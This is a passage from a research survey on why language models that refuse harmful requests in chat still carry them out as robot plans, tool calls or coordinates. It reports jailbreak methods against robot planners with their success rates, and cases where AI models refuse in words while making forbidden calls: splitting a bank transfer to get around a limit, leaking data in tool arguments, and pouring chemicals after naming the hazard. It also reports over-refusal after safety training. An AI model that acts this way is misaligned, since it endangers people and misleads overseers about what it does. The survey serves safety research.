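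The team then ran four attacks on Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model made for robots. Across all 590 harmful instructions, conceptual deception succeeded about 75% of the time, RoboPAIR about 56%, the role-play attack from BadRobot about 22%, and safety misalignment about 9%. Success rates varied widely between scenes. Conceptual deception got an "okay" for 99% of the instructions in one dataset of robot-arm tasks, but for only 29% in another robotics dataset.

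Wang and colleagues tested the same attacks on GPT-4o with 300 unsafe household instructions and checked whether the harm occurred in the simulator. They first ran the attacks without any guardrail. The table lists their results beside those from the other studies.

| Study | Planner | What counts as success | Plain | Role-play | Safety misalignment | Conceptual deception | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
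| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4-turbo | Harmful action | 25% | 83% | 66% | 65% | – |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-VL | Judge's rating of the response | 29% | 56% | 34% | 30% | 63% |
| Yeke and colleagues | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | "Okay" verdict | 12% | 22% | 9% | 75% | 56% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Harm in the simulator | – | 55% | 48% | 32% | 50% |

The studies disagree on which disguise works best. Conceptual deception was the strongest attack on Gemini Robotics-ER and the weakest on GPT-4o, and on Qwen3-VL it did no better than asking plainly. The studies use different planners and tasks, which could explain some of the disagreement, but how they define success probably matters too.

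In RoboJailBench, the model judges the reworded instruction. If the rewording has removed everything that made the request harmful, "okay" is a reasonable answer, and the test does not check whether the robot would still cause the harm. The simulator does check this, so an innocent version of the vase command might get past a planner but leave the vase standing because it no longer specifies what to push. This may be part of the reason the 32% is lower.

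Safety misalignment scored low in RoboJailBench because the sentence it adds exploits planners that can refuse in one field and act in another, and that benchmark allowed only a single verdict. It scored slightly lower than plain commands. In a test by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o had to write actions, and the same attack led to harm in 48% of attempts. Their test did not include plain harmful commands, so it is unclear how much of the 48% the attack added.

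### Models that turn instructions directly into movement

Vision-language-action models raise a different problem, because many of them have no separate written plan and little or no training in refusal. In their survey of these models' safety, Li and colleagues nevertheless list RoboPAIR and BadRobot among the jailbreaks that threaten them. They apply BadRobot's observation to models that generate words and movements from one vocabulary, and argue that such a model could assign a high probability to a verbal refusal and still give a dangerous movement enough probability to be generated. BadRobot's experiments do not establish this, because they used language and vision-language models that wrote plans for separate software to carry out.

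*AttackVLA* (2025) describes earlier work that also attacked these models through their text input, inserting chosen tokens into users' instructions to produce specific wrong actions. The method resembles POEX but targets a movement instead of a plan. In the survey's notation, the attacker looks for k extra tokens δ that minimise E[L(π(o, p ⊕ δ), u)], where p is the original instruction, o is what the camera shows, π gives the model's movement, and u is the movement the attacker wants. L measures the difference between the two movements, and E is the average over different camera views. The search needs access to the model's internals.

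The survey calls this prompt injection, while *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes it as a jailbreak-style search. It is a jailbreak only in a loose sense, because the string steers a model that may never have learned to decline anything, whereas a chatbot jailbreak gets the model to do something it has learned to decline. In the vase example, the attacker might need the string only if the model failed to understand "push the vase off the shelf" or lacked the skill to do it.

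Steering a robot is also harder than getting one harmful answer. Each movement changes what the camera sees, and the model uses the new image to choose its next movement, so the added tokens must keep working as the scene changes. Tokens that cause only one wrong movement may not be enough to bring the gripper to the vase.

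## The same request answered in words, as a tool call and as coordinates

Most of the attacks described so far changed several things at once. CipherChat added a role and harmful examples to the cipher, CodeMimicry banned refusal words, and RoboPAIR kept rewriting its request until it worked. When such an attack succeeds, it is hard to tell how much the format contributed. Matched requests keep the intent of one request and change only its format, so each request serves as its own control. If a model refuses to say how to push the neighbour's vase off the shelf but supplies the movement when asked for it, its refusal has not carried over to the new format, and persuasion can't explain the difference.

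Matching also lets researchers count how many of the requests a model refused in words led to a harmful action when it had tools. This is a better measure than a comparison of two averages. Suppose a model refuses half of a set of requests in words and acts on half of them when it has tools. Those averages would be the same whether it acted only on the requests it answered in words, in which case every refusal carried over, or only on the ones it refused.

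The match is rarely exact, because a request for an action usually has to name a tool, a recipient or a target that a question can leave out.

### Browser agents and bank transfers

*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 harmful tasks, such as clicking on adverts to commit fraud, both as chat requests and as instructions for a browser agent. A browser agent is a model that can click and type in a web browser. GPT-4o complied with 12% of the requests in chat and attempted 74% as an agent, without any jailbreak. Agents built on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 attempted 11% and 10%.

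The team also gave the models the agent's version of each request with dummy tools, such as one for sending email, but no browser. The models refused about as often as in chat, so neither the new wording nor the tools explain the gap. Adding about 25,000 tokens of web page content before the chat requests also made little difference, except with Gemini 1.5. Kumar and colleagues suspect that refusal training had covered function calls but not the long, many-step prompts of an agent.

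The number of steps may also matter simply because each one gives the model another chance to comply. A refusal usually ends a chat exchange, but the agent's software responds by prompting the model for the next action. In several logs, the agent apologised a few times and then clicked. Robot software gives the model a similar chance when it prompts again after an invalid plan.

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a similar result from another team. Their web agent failed to refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, although the underlying model refused all of them when used without the agent.

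*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) compares responses to identically worded requests with and without tools. The simulated bank's rules forbade transfers above $1,000 and splitting larger sums to get around that limit. Without tools, Llama 3.1 70B never suggested breaking the rules. With a transfer tool, it made or attempted forbidden transfers on 63% of the baseline requests, and on 85% when the prompt described the transfer as something like an internal correction. In one example, it declined to move $2,000 in chat, then used the tool to send $1,000 twice.

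The requests were ordinary office tasks with a rule attached. Mistral 7B broke the rule on none of the baseline requests but on 76% of those with the vaguer description, so access to a tool was not always enough to make the model break the rule. The results show that a model can stop following a stated rule when it is able to act. Following a stated rule is related to refusal training but is not the same thing.

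### Refusals beside forbidden tool calls

The GAP benchmark (Cartagena and Teixeira, *Mind the GAP*, February 2026) tests whether a model refuses in words while attempting a forbidden tool call in the same interaction. It gave six models mock tools in six fields, including medicine, finance and law. Each field had seven harmful scenarios, five of which used jailbreak techniques. Fixed rules checked whether the model attempted a forbidden call, and a pattern matcher checked whether its final message refused without revealing private data. An interaction counted as a GAP case if both happened. BadRobot describes a similar mismatch in robots, where a model's output contains an apology alongside a list of actions.

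The text reply and the tool call answer the same prompt, so the prompt's wording can't explain any difference between them. But there is no separate chat version to show what the model would have done without tools.

| Model | Forbidden call, neutral prompt | Forbidden call, safety prompt | Refusal beside a forbidden call, neutral prompt | Refusal beside a forbidden call, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
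| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 27% | 21% | 7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67% | 43% | 4% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 62% | 4% | 7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70% | 36% | 8% | 6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 77% | 40% | 7% | 4% |

The safety prompt told the models to check that each action was authorised and, when a request seemed to break privacy rules, to explain themselves instead of calling a tool. Every model still produced some GAP cases under this prompt, 219 in total, or about 5% of roughly 4,500 interactions. Only about one in seven of the forbidden calls came with a refusal.

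Models sometimes refused a request in words but also attempted the forbidden tool call. Under a third prompt, which encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words in 266 interactions and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79.3%). Under the safety prompt, this share ranged from 1.0% for Claude to 31.3% for DeepSeek.

Some of these cases are less contradictory than they look. The models wrote their final message after the tool calls, so a model might have opened a patient's records, seen what they contained and declined to pass them on. A late refusal still limits the harm from a leak, but it wouldn't save the vase, because the arm would already have knocked it to the floor.

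Other cases are harder to excuse. GPT-5.2 sometimes wrote "[REDACTED]" in its reply while putting the real personal details in the arguments of a tool call. In one interaction, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the prompt was a jailbreak and that it would not comply. It then requested four passwords and keys for live systems, on the grounds that the tools' access controls would stop anything improper. A robot planner could make the same mistake by relying on a collision check that its developers never installed.

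Claude's rate of forbidden calls was low mostly because it seldom used tools. Under the neutral prompt, it made no call in 74% of interactions. Each of the six models made a forbidden call in 76% to 89% of the interactions in which it used a tool. This is unsurprising, because in most of the fields any call to a tool that returned sensitive data broke the rules.

Cartagena and Teixeira propose that models choose their words and their tool calls through partly separate internal processes, and that refusal training mainly affects the process that chooses words. They present this as a hypothesis because they could observe only the models' outputs.

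### Conditioned divergence

*Behavior Beyond Text*, from October 2026, adds the missing chat version and examines the models' internals. It gives five open models 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request appears as a chat prompt without tools, as an ordinary prompt with tools, and as a prompt with tools and jailbreak-style pressure. Twenty fixed rules identify unsafe tool calls, such as those that request protected health data or omit a required approval.

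The study's main measure is conditioned divergence:

D = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools) ÷ (requests refused in chat)

Qwen3-14B refused 289 of the 384 requests (75.3%) in chat. When the same requests came with tools and no added pressure, it made an unsafe call on 150 of those 289, so D is 51.9%. D covers only the requests a model refused in chat, so a model can't lower its score by refusing very little there.

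Qwen made unsafe calls on 209 of all 384 requests (54.4%), so 59 of them must have come from the 95 requests it had answered in chat, a rate of 62%. The rate for requests it had refused in chat was 52%, only 10 percentage points lower. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for the other models.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal (D) | Unsafe call when chat did not refuse |
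|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 14% |

In every model, unsafe calls were less common after a chat refusal, so refusal partly carries over to tool calls. It carried over best in Llama and Gemma, where a chat refusal roughly halved the risk of an unsafe call. Command R has the lowest D, but it called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

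Jailbreak pressure raised D for only two of the five models, from 51.9% to 65.7% for Qwen and from 28.7% to 34.7% for Mistral. Compared with a neutral system prompt, one with safety instructions cut D from 25% to 3% for Gemma, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

The wording also differed between the chat and tool versions, which weakens the comparison. The tool prompts named particular tools and included instructions to use them, while the chat prompts never mentioned tools. The paper acknowledges that it can't attribute the remaining failures to the tools. Sending the tool-style wording without supplying any tools would control for this. The bank experiment kept its wording fixed and still found a large change, but it tested only two models on one task.

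### A weaker refusal signal

The team then tested whether the direction that controls refusal in chat also controls it in tool calls. They computed the direction for each model from harmful and harmless chat prompts, much as Arditi and colleagues had done, and measured how far the activations lay along it just before the model started its answer. This value was lower in four of the five models when the request came with tools, and it did not change in Llama.

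A weaker signal predicted an unsafe call in all five models. When one prompt that led to an unsafe call was paired at random with one that did not, the first had the weaker signal 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance.

The team restored the signal to test whether its weakness causes the unsafe calls. They changed x, the activation with tools, to x + (x′·r̂ − x·r̂)r̂, where x′ is the activation for the matched chat prompt and r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length one. This sets the signal to its strength in chat and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

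| Model | Unsafe calls prevented | Replaced by a safe call | Replaced by no call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 9% | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 34% | 6% | 29% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 90% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13% | 3% | 9% |

Restoring the signal prevented only a minority of unsafe calls in every model except Gemma, which had made few to begin with. When an unsafe call was prevented, the model usually made no call at all, and 80% to 96% of the remaining calls were unsafe. The signal seems to affect whether a model acts more than which action it chooses. That might be acceptable for the vase, since an arm that stays still does no damage. But strengthening the signal further also suppressed useful work. The strongest setting that left Qwen's output coherent cut unsafe calls from 54% to 24% of harmful requests, and cut tool use on harmless requests from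 66% to 48%.

The team probably did not isolate refusal. Removing the direction should have made Qwen and Gemma refuse less often in chat, but they refused more often. Arditi and colleagues had warned that such directions might instead represent a concept like "harm" or "danger". The failure to prevent more tool calls may therefore mean that refusal has limited influence on tool use, or that one direction captures only part of refusal.

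*Before Retrieval Begins* found equally mixed results with a direction computed from written refusals. Adding this direction just before the model decided whether to call a tool lowered the rate of harmful calls by 71.4 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo but raised it by 11.9 points in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with adding a random direction.

### The same question answered with coordinates

A tool call still contains words, such as the tool's name. Coordinates are closer to what a robot uses. In visual grounding, a model that accepts images answers by marking a point or drawing a box around an object, and a robot can then reach for that spot. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals when models were asked for words and when they were asked for coordinates, using 15,401 matched pairs. Each pair presents the same image and harmful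 question twice, once for a free answer in words and once in the model's usual template for locating things. The software did not force the model to output coordinates, so it could still refuse in a sentence.

The pairs cover three domains. In 659, the image is harmless but the request makes the purpose harmful. In another 14,578, the request is to pick out a person based on a stereotype. The last 164 come from Asimov-2.0, a robot-safety benchmark whose rules the team turned into harmful goals. One such request is to identify the object that would roll off a moving conveyor belt and injure someone nearby. Stereotype questions make up 95% of the pairs, so the large total is weak evidence about robots, and the results are best read by domain. The table shows refusal rates.

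| Model | Robot safety: words | Robot safety: coordinates | Direct harm: words | Direct harm: coordinates | Social bias: words | Social bias: coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.0% | 39.6% | 93.6% | 74.1% | 88.9% | 40.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 27.4% | 3.7% | 56.8% | 7.7% | 73.4% | 5.3% |
| Molmo2-8B | 39.6% | 12.2% | 45.3% | 1.6% | 42.3% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 45.7% | 4.9% | 78.0% | 9.7% | 88.8% | 15.0% |
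| VisionReasoner-7B | 20.1% | 3.0% | 41.0% | 3.9% | 86.1% | 0.6% |
| Average | 43.8% | 12.7% | 62.9% | 19.4% | 75.9% | 16.7% |

In every domain, every model refused less often when answering in coordinates than in words. The average gap was 44 percentage points for direct harm, 59 for social bias and 31 for robot safety. The robot safety gap is the smallest mainly because most models refused few of those requests even in words.

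Results by target are available for two of the models. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 91.7% of the robot-safety requests aimed at people when it answered in words and 2.8% when it answered in coordinates. The percentages imply 36 such requests, of which it refused 33 in words and one in coordinates. It refused 40% of requests to damage property, like the one about the vase, in words and 6% in coordinates.

Gemini 3.5 Flash adapted the requests, judged the answers and was also one of the models tested. Its judging shows no sign of favouring its own answers, since its refusal rates in coordinates are among the lowest. The judge also counted an empty answer, or a box around something irrelevant, as a refusal. Models that failed to find the target would therefore look safer in coordinates than they were, and the true gap would be larger than the measured one.

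VisionReasoner writes out its reasoning before it gives coordinates. On the social-bias requests, its reasoning included an argument for refusal 64.5% of the time, but the model still complied by marking a target in its final answer in more than 99% of cases.

### Offering a way to refuse

Coordinates leave no obvious place for a refusal, so the models might have complied because the template seemed to require a box. The team tested this with two system prompts. The first told the model not to help with dangerous or unethical requests. The second added that the model could refuse within the required format by returning a dummy box in the corner of the image, [0,0,1,1], which the judge counted as a refusal. The team excluded Molmo2 from this test because it has no system prompt. These are the results for robot safety.

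| Model | Coordinates, no system prompt | Coordinates, safety prompt | Coordinates, placeholder offered | Words, placeholder prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.6% | 65.9% | 73.2% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.7% | 11.6% | 23.8% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.9% | 8.5% | 11.0% | 81.1% |
| VisionReasoner-7B | 3.0% | 4.3% | 1.2% | 43.3% |

The placeholder prompt helped Claude considerably, but all four models still refused less often in coordinates than in words. The same was true in the other two domains. On social bias, Qwen's refusals in coordinates fell from 15.0% without a system prompt to 11.8% with the placeholder. The prompt also made Qwen refuse 43.7% of the harmless direct-harm controls in words, up from none.

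The two smaller models resemble Llama-3.1-8B, which rarely chose the refusal option in Chen and colleagues' multiple-choice questions. They had a valid way to refuse and seldom used it, so a format that leaves no room for refusal can't be their main problem.

### Teaching refusal in one format and testing it in another

If the models lack suitable training, teaching them to refuse requests for coordinates should help. Shayegani and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B and VisionReasoner-7B on 120 to 300 harmful requests paired with refusals, 1,400 or 2,200 harmless requests paired with normal answers, and 1,548 ordinary object-location exercises. One version of each model learned to refuse in a plain sentence, and the other learned to return the dummy box and a written refusal in its usual format.

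After training, both models refused more often when asked to answer in coordinates on the robot-safety set, although none of the training examples came from that set. Qwen's refusal rate rose from 4.9% to 68.9% when trained with plain refusals and to 89.6% with placeholders. VisionReasoner's rose from 3.0% to 85.4% and 72.6%, respectively. Both models located objects about as well as before. The plain-refusal version of Qwen still refused more of the requests aimed at people (97.2%) than of those aimed at property (64%).

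The team also retrained the plain version of Qwen from the original model with parts of the training data removed. Two of these experiments test the direction of transfer between words and coordinates. One kept only the refusals and harmless safety examples in words, and the other kept only those in coordinates. Both kept the 1,548 location exercises.

| Safety training for Qwen3-VL-8B | Direct harm: coordinates | Social bias: coordinates | Robot safety: coordinates | Robot safety: words | Over-refusal on a separate test |
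|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7% | 15.0% | 4.9% | 45.7% | 15.3% |
| Words only | 1.8% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 63.4% | 27.3% |
| Coordinates only | 94.2% | 91.7% | 71.3% | 84.8% | 55.0% |
| Both | 96.5% | 92.8% | 68.9% | 79.9% | 24.7% |

Training the model to refuse in words made its worded answers safer on direct harm and robot safety, but in all three domains it refused less often in coordinates than the original model did. Training it to refuse in coordinates made it safer in both formats but also led it to over-refuse. This version declined 55% of the harmless questions in MOSSBench, a test that supplied none of the training data.

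The two conditions were not equally strong, because the words-only training had 20 refusals, all about direct harm, while the coordinates-only training had 100 across direct harm and social bias. Shayegani and colleagues reply that 20 were enough to raise refusal in words, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation. That is reasonable, but a run with 100 refusals in words would be more convincing. The location exercises may also explain why the rates fell below the starting point. They gave the model more than a thousand requests for coordinates, all answered with coordinates, and the words-only condition included no examples of refusing such a request.

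The evidence for transfer from coordinates to words is stronger. The placeholder version of Qwen was trained on 300 refusals, all of requests for coordinates, but its refusal rate in words also rose in every domain. On robot safety it rose from 45.7% to 88.4%. The training also included 1,000 harmless questions answered in words, and this version's over-refusal rate on MOSSBench was 27.0%, about half that of the coordinates-only version. The coordinates-only version's extra over-refusal therefore seems to come from leaving out harmless questions in words rather than from teaching refusal in coordinates.

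The asymmetry may arise because Qwen already refused many harmful requests in words, so the new examples could strengthen an existing tendency, while it had almost no such tendency when asked for coordinates. The model's activations are consistent with this explanation. Before the extra training, harmful requests for coordinates lay closer to harmless text along a refusal direction computed from ordinary prose, while the same requests in words lay further towards harmful text. Training shifted both kinds of request towards the harmful side, with a larger shift for coordinates.

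Refusals in words sometimes carry over to actions, as the plain-text training in *Before Retrieval Begins* showed. It lowered the rate of harmful calls to a web tool by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo, 54.8 in Hermes-3 and 19.6 in Llama-3.1-8B, and these three still called the tool for at least 94.9% of harmless requests. Of the other four models, two stopped using the tool for harmless requests, one used it less, and one produced repeated fragments of tool calls. The training contained no tool calls, so unlike the location exercises, it did not reinforce always answering in the action format. A tool call is also closer to ordinary text than the coordinates of a box are. Either difference could explain why the two studies had different results.

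The training results come from two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. These results are not very independent, since VisionReasoner builds on an earlier Qwen model, and only Qwen3-VL-8B was used to compare words with coordinates. That comparison can't show that a larger model with far more refusal training would need separate examples for every format. Without a safety prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 74.1% of the direct-harm requests to be answered in coordinates, so some models evidently refuse such requests much more often. Anthropic has not made public whether it trained the model on such requests or whether the model's refusals in words carried over to coordinates.

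The requests also stated their harmful purpose in plain language, whichever way the model answered. They are like a user asking for the vase to fall and leaving the system to work out where to push, rather than a user dictating a 30 cm sweep. A box also only identifies a target. To push the vase off the shelf, an arm needs a series of movements as well, and the study did not test whether a model that had learned to withhold the box would also withhold the movements.

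## Where the comparison between text and robot disguises holds and where it fails

The argument from precedent for using text jailbreaks as a guide to robots is that mismatched generalization extends to action interfaces. Developers teach refusal mainly in prose, and it does not carry over to other formats the model can use, such as ciphers and program code. Robot commands are another such format, so a model that refuses a request in conversation will probably carry it out through a robot.

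### Testing the argument

Outsiders mostly have to guess whether refusal training is mainly in prose. Small research training recipes, such as the one in *Before Retrieval Begins*, describe their data in full, but researchers who test commercial models on robots have to infer the training from the models' behaviour. In *BadRobot*, Zhang and colleagues state that safety data favour natural language over code, but they give no figures.

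*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) offers some indirect evidence. Alt gave six models eleven tasks in six settings, from a chat question about an imagined robot to control of a simulated arm. The instructions were harmless in themselves, but something in the scene made them dangerous to follow. In one task, the two bottles for making up a buffer solution held bleach and hydrochloric acid. The clue to the danger was available in every setting. Three models with public weights acted unsafely far more often when they controlled the arm. The share of unsafe episodes rose from 2% to 80% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from 12% to 80% for Kimi K3 and from 42% to 90% for Qwen3.8-27B. Three commercial models, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Fable 5.2, showed no measurable increase.

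Alt suggests that refusal training covers conversations much better than control loops. The commercial models would fit this explanation if their developers had trained them more broadly to act as agents, but Alt could not check this. If they did, refusal training for those models is no longer mainly in prose.

Yet *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) found a large drop in refusals in two of the same commercial models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The study gave seven commercial models five dangerous tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of requests for written instructions, but only 25% when they had to write robot code and 19% when they positioned a simulated gripper themselves. All seven refused less often when they controlled the robot.

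The two studies may disagree because their software gave models different ways to stop. Both used a framework called Inspect Robots. Alt's models could speak to the operator and end the task at any point, but Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, reports that the only exit in an earlier version, `give_up`, was meant for goals that cannot be achieved. Alt's models also called ready-made skills such as `pick` and `pour`. That can't fully explain the disagreement, because Sun and colleagues' models seldom refused even when they wrote code for a pick-and-place robot. Neither of the two Inspect Robots studies varied these features separately.

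A planner can clearly handle robot commands, but carrying out a command and foreseeing its result are separate abilities. A model that can read a cipher, by contrast, usually has everything it needs to recognise the harm. In the 174 runs Sun and colleagues recorded on a real robot in which a model went along with the burner task, no model mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models cited these dangers in conversation. In another task, GPT-6 Sol never recognised a baby doll as a doll. A robot can therefore do harm because its model failed to see or foresee it, which is a different failure from reading a harmful request and obeying it.

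In the matched requests, refusal carried over only partly between text and robot control, with exceptions in both directions. Two Claude models agreed to every written request from a user about stabbing the doll, yet models controlling the gripper refused that task more often than any other. The argument does not apply to a vision-language-action model that never had refusal training.

### What a disguise can hide

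The comparison looks closer than it is because researchers use the same word, jailbreak, for attacks that hide different things.

A cipher hides the words of a request. Program code and JSON hide the kind of task by making the request look like programming or form-filling. Describing a robot task as low-level steps hides its purpose or consequence, and the nearest equivalents in text are attacks that split a request into several harmless-looking pieces.

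One attack can hide several things at once. CodeAttack's reversed word lists obscured both the words and the task, and dictated movements remove the alarming words and the purpose. Evidence about ciphers is therefore a poor guide to dictated movements, even though neither looks like ordinary conversation.

A model can refuse less often when a request leaves out its purpose, even if the request stays in plain English. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) worded each of 100 hazards at four levels, for example from the general "Causing harm to property" to the concrete instruction to put eggs in a microwave and turn it on. With GPT-4 as the model, a planner design called ReAct refused 48% of the most general versions and 19% of the most concrete. Another, LLM-Planner, went from 63% to 10%. Five of the nine designs never refused at any level, so the software around the model also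 matters. GPT-4 is old, but the result is relevant to experiments with low-level commands, where some of the drop in refusals that researchers attribute to format could come from the missing purpose.

### Restating the request

A tester can separate the effect of a format from the effect of missing information by restating the request in plain prose, using only facts the model already had. If the model now refuses, the format caused it to comply earlier, and if it still complies, it lacked information.

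The table applies this to the vase, for a model that declines the plain request. The results are predictions, not measurements.

| What the model received | The same content in plain prose | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Letter-shift cipher | "Push my neighbour's vase off the shelf." | Refusal: the format was the problem |
| Unfinished function | "Push my neighbour's vase off the shelf." | Refusal: the format was the problem |
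| JSON plan | "Push my neighbour's vase off the shelf." | Refusal: the format was the problem |
| Dictated movements, no camera | "Raise the gripper, move it to this point and sweep it 30 cm to the left." | Compliance: information was missing |
| Dictated movements, with a camera image | "Sweep the gripper 30 cm to the left, through the spot where a vase is standing." | Uncertain: the model can foresee the fall but does not know the owner |
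| Dictated movements, after the model refused the plain request | "Make the movement that pushes my neighbour's vase off the shelf." | Refusal: the format was the problem |

The movements are the same in the last three rows, but the result changes with what else the model has been told or shown. Whether coordinates disguise a task therefore depends on that other information.

The restatement must not do the model's reasoning for it. If the model has seen a can of compressed air, the tester may name the can but should not add that it could explode.

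In many robot experiments, the instruction is already in plain English and only the answer changes format. The equivalent test is to let the model answer in words. Sun and colleagues came close to this by giving models the same list of objects whether they had to describe a robot's plan in words or move its gripper. When describing the plan, the models refused 51 of 70 requests to put the can on the burner, 53 of 70 to put a screwdriver in a toaster, and 68 of 70 to put a lithium power bank in water. When moving the gripper, they refused none. A lack of object names can't explain that difference, but moving the gripper also involved camera images and many steps, so the comparison does not isolate the answer format.

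Grover ran a similar test on GPT-6 Astra with a real arm and three household tasks, such as putting a knife in a toy basket. When the model first had to say whether it would carry out the instruction, it declined all 15 times and raised no objection to 15 harmless alternatives. When it controlled the arm, it refused none of the 15 dangerous instructions. The starting camera images were the same.

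The restatement test indicates that no information was missing. But the question also prompted a judgement about safety, which the control loop never did, so the two conditions differed in more than format. Grover did not try adding a safety reminder to the loop. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) reports that reminding robot agents that the people, babies and animals in their images are living beings raised their refusal rate from 27.3% to 36.6%. The tasks were different, but this result suggests that a reminder would close only part of the gap Grover found.

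The test can also mislead when a model complies with both versions, because the model may have all the facts and not object. *SafeAgentBench* gives "Break the Vase" as an example of a concrete task, and the most cautious of its nine planner designs refused only 10% of the concrete hazardous tasks. The tester can check for this by adding any facts that might be missing. If the model then refuses, it lacked information. If it still complies, the attacker needed no disguise, because the model's refusal training does not cover that harm even in prose.

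### Commands that contain no harm

Decoding a cipher recovers the harmful request, but the robot command "walk forward one metre" has no hidden meaning. Robey and colleagues make this point in their discussion of RoboPAIR. Walking forward is harmful only if someone is in the way, and an order to deliver a bomb is harmful only if the robot is carrying one. By contrast, people tend to regard a chatbot's instructions for making a bomb as harmful in themselves. If the harm of a command depends on the situation, a robot that obeys a harmless-looking command has not necessarily failed to refuse a harmful one.

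Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, make the objection more precise by distinguishing two kinds of harm. A harm is explicit in the instruction if the model could conclude from the instruction and its general knowledge that carrying out the instruction is unsafe. It is grounded in the environment if the model also needs what it observes to reach that conclusion. For example, an order to turn on a switch seems harmless until the camera shows that the switch powers a soldering iron lying on a wooden desk.

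Ciphers and code disguise harms that are explicit in the instruction, whereas dictated movements turn an explicit harm into one that depends on the environment. A third case, which Sun and Zhang do not define, is an action that is harmful even though h(I, K, O) = 0. The dictated sweep is an example if nothing in the camera image shows that the vase is the neighbour's, and refusal training could not then help a model recognise the harm.

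Models can sometimes recognize a danger that arises only when an ordinary instruction is combined with an ordinary scene. *Refusals That Bend* (2026) includes a task in which a robot must put steel wrenches into a bin, with an active MRI scanner nearby. Tidying is harmless and so is each object, but moving steel tools towards the scanner's magnet is dangerous. The planner refused 41.6% of 281 such tasks. But when the researchers edited the scenes of the refused tasks, the planner accepted 64.9% of those tasks with at least one of the objects tried.

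Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, take the objection further and argue that refusal is the wrong tool for actions. They say a chatbot's harm lies in its text, so withholding the text prevents the harm, and a model can learn from examples which text to withhold. The harm of an action depends on how the authority it uses, auth(a), compares with the authority the user granted, A. An action goes too far when auth(a) ⊈ A, meaning it uses some authority the user never granted. For example, a command to delete an account looks the same whether or not the user had permission to order it.

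Li and Zhao conclude that training on inputs and outputs can teach a model only superficial signs of danger and can even make it less safe. Permissions would have to be enforced outside the model. They present both claims about training as falsifiable.

The vase example fits their account well, because the same push is acceptable if the owner asked for it. The account also shows that counting refusals can miss errors. Suppose the user asks the arm to clear away some books and it sweeps the neighbour's vase off the shelf with them. A refusal score would record no error because the model complied with a harmless request, even though the arm did something the user had no right to order.

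But Li and Zhao conclude too quickly that the model has no access to information the command leaves out. The command does not include the owner's permission, but the model's decision can depend on everything in its input, which may include who owns the vase. In Yu and colleagues' bank experiment, for example, the prompt stated the transfer limit that the models broke. Shayegani and colleagues' training on coordinates also worked when requests stated the harmful purpose. Their words-only training backfired, however, which gives some support to Li and Zhao's warning.

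Permission also doesn't settle whether an action is safe. A laboratory supervisor may be entitled to use both bleach and acid, but mixing them still releases chlorine. Li and Zhao base their case on software agents, for which permissions cover more of the likely harm than they do for a machine that can injure people.

The better reply to the objection is that the scene, the conversation history and the names of objects often supply information that the command leaves out. In 73% of the unsafe episodes in *SayDo*, the model pointed out the hazard before acting. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote in its reasoning that bleach and acid would produce chlorine, decided to mention this in its report, and went ahead with the pour. On Sun and colleagues' real robot, Claude Fable 5.1 read the ammonia and bleach labels in 21 of 22 trials, and in 18 of those 21 it tried to pour both chemicals into one cup. In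 Robey and colleagues' tests, the refused request was still in the conversation when the robot dog obeyed the movement commands.

In the same RoboPAIR study, a small change in wording was enough to make a self-driving model comply with harmful requests. The model refused nearly every request that described a harmful manoeuvre and referred directly to its input video. It generally complied when the prompt asked for a plan and used the video only as background, although the danger was visible in both cases.

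These cases count against the objection, but not all failures are like them. In 32% of the unsafe episodes in which *SayDo*'s models controlled a robot step by step, the model never mentioned the hazard in its visible output or reasoning. Misidentifying the object was the most common problem in Sun and colleagues' transcripts. The objection holds for a sweep dictated to an arm with no camera and no relevant history, but it is much weaker when the model has described the danger and continues anyway.

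### Normal code and working plans

Few chatbot users need an invented cipher, so a chatbot can treat a message in one as suspicious with little disruption. A robot planner can't treat code that way, because some planners work in code. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems in which coding agents write robot programs, run them, inspect the failures and revise. Such an agent routinely works on unfinished functions that move an arm.

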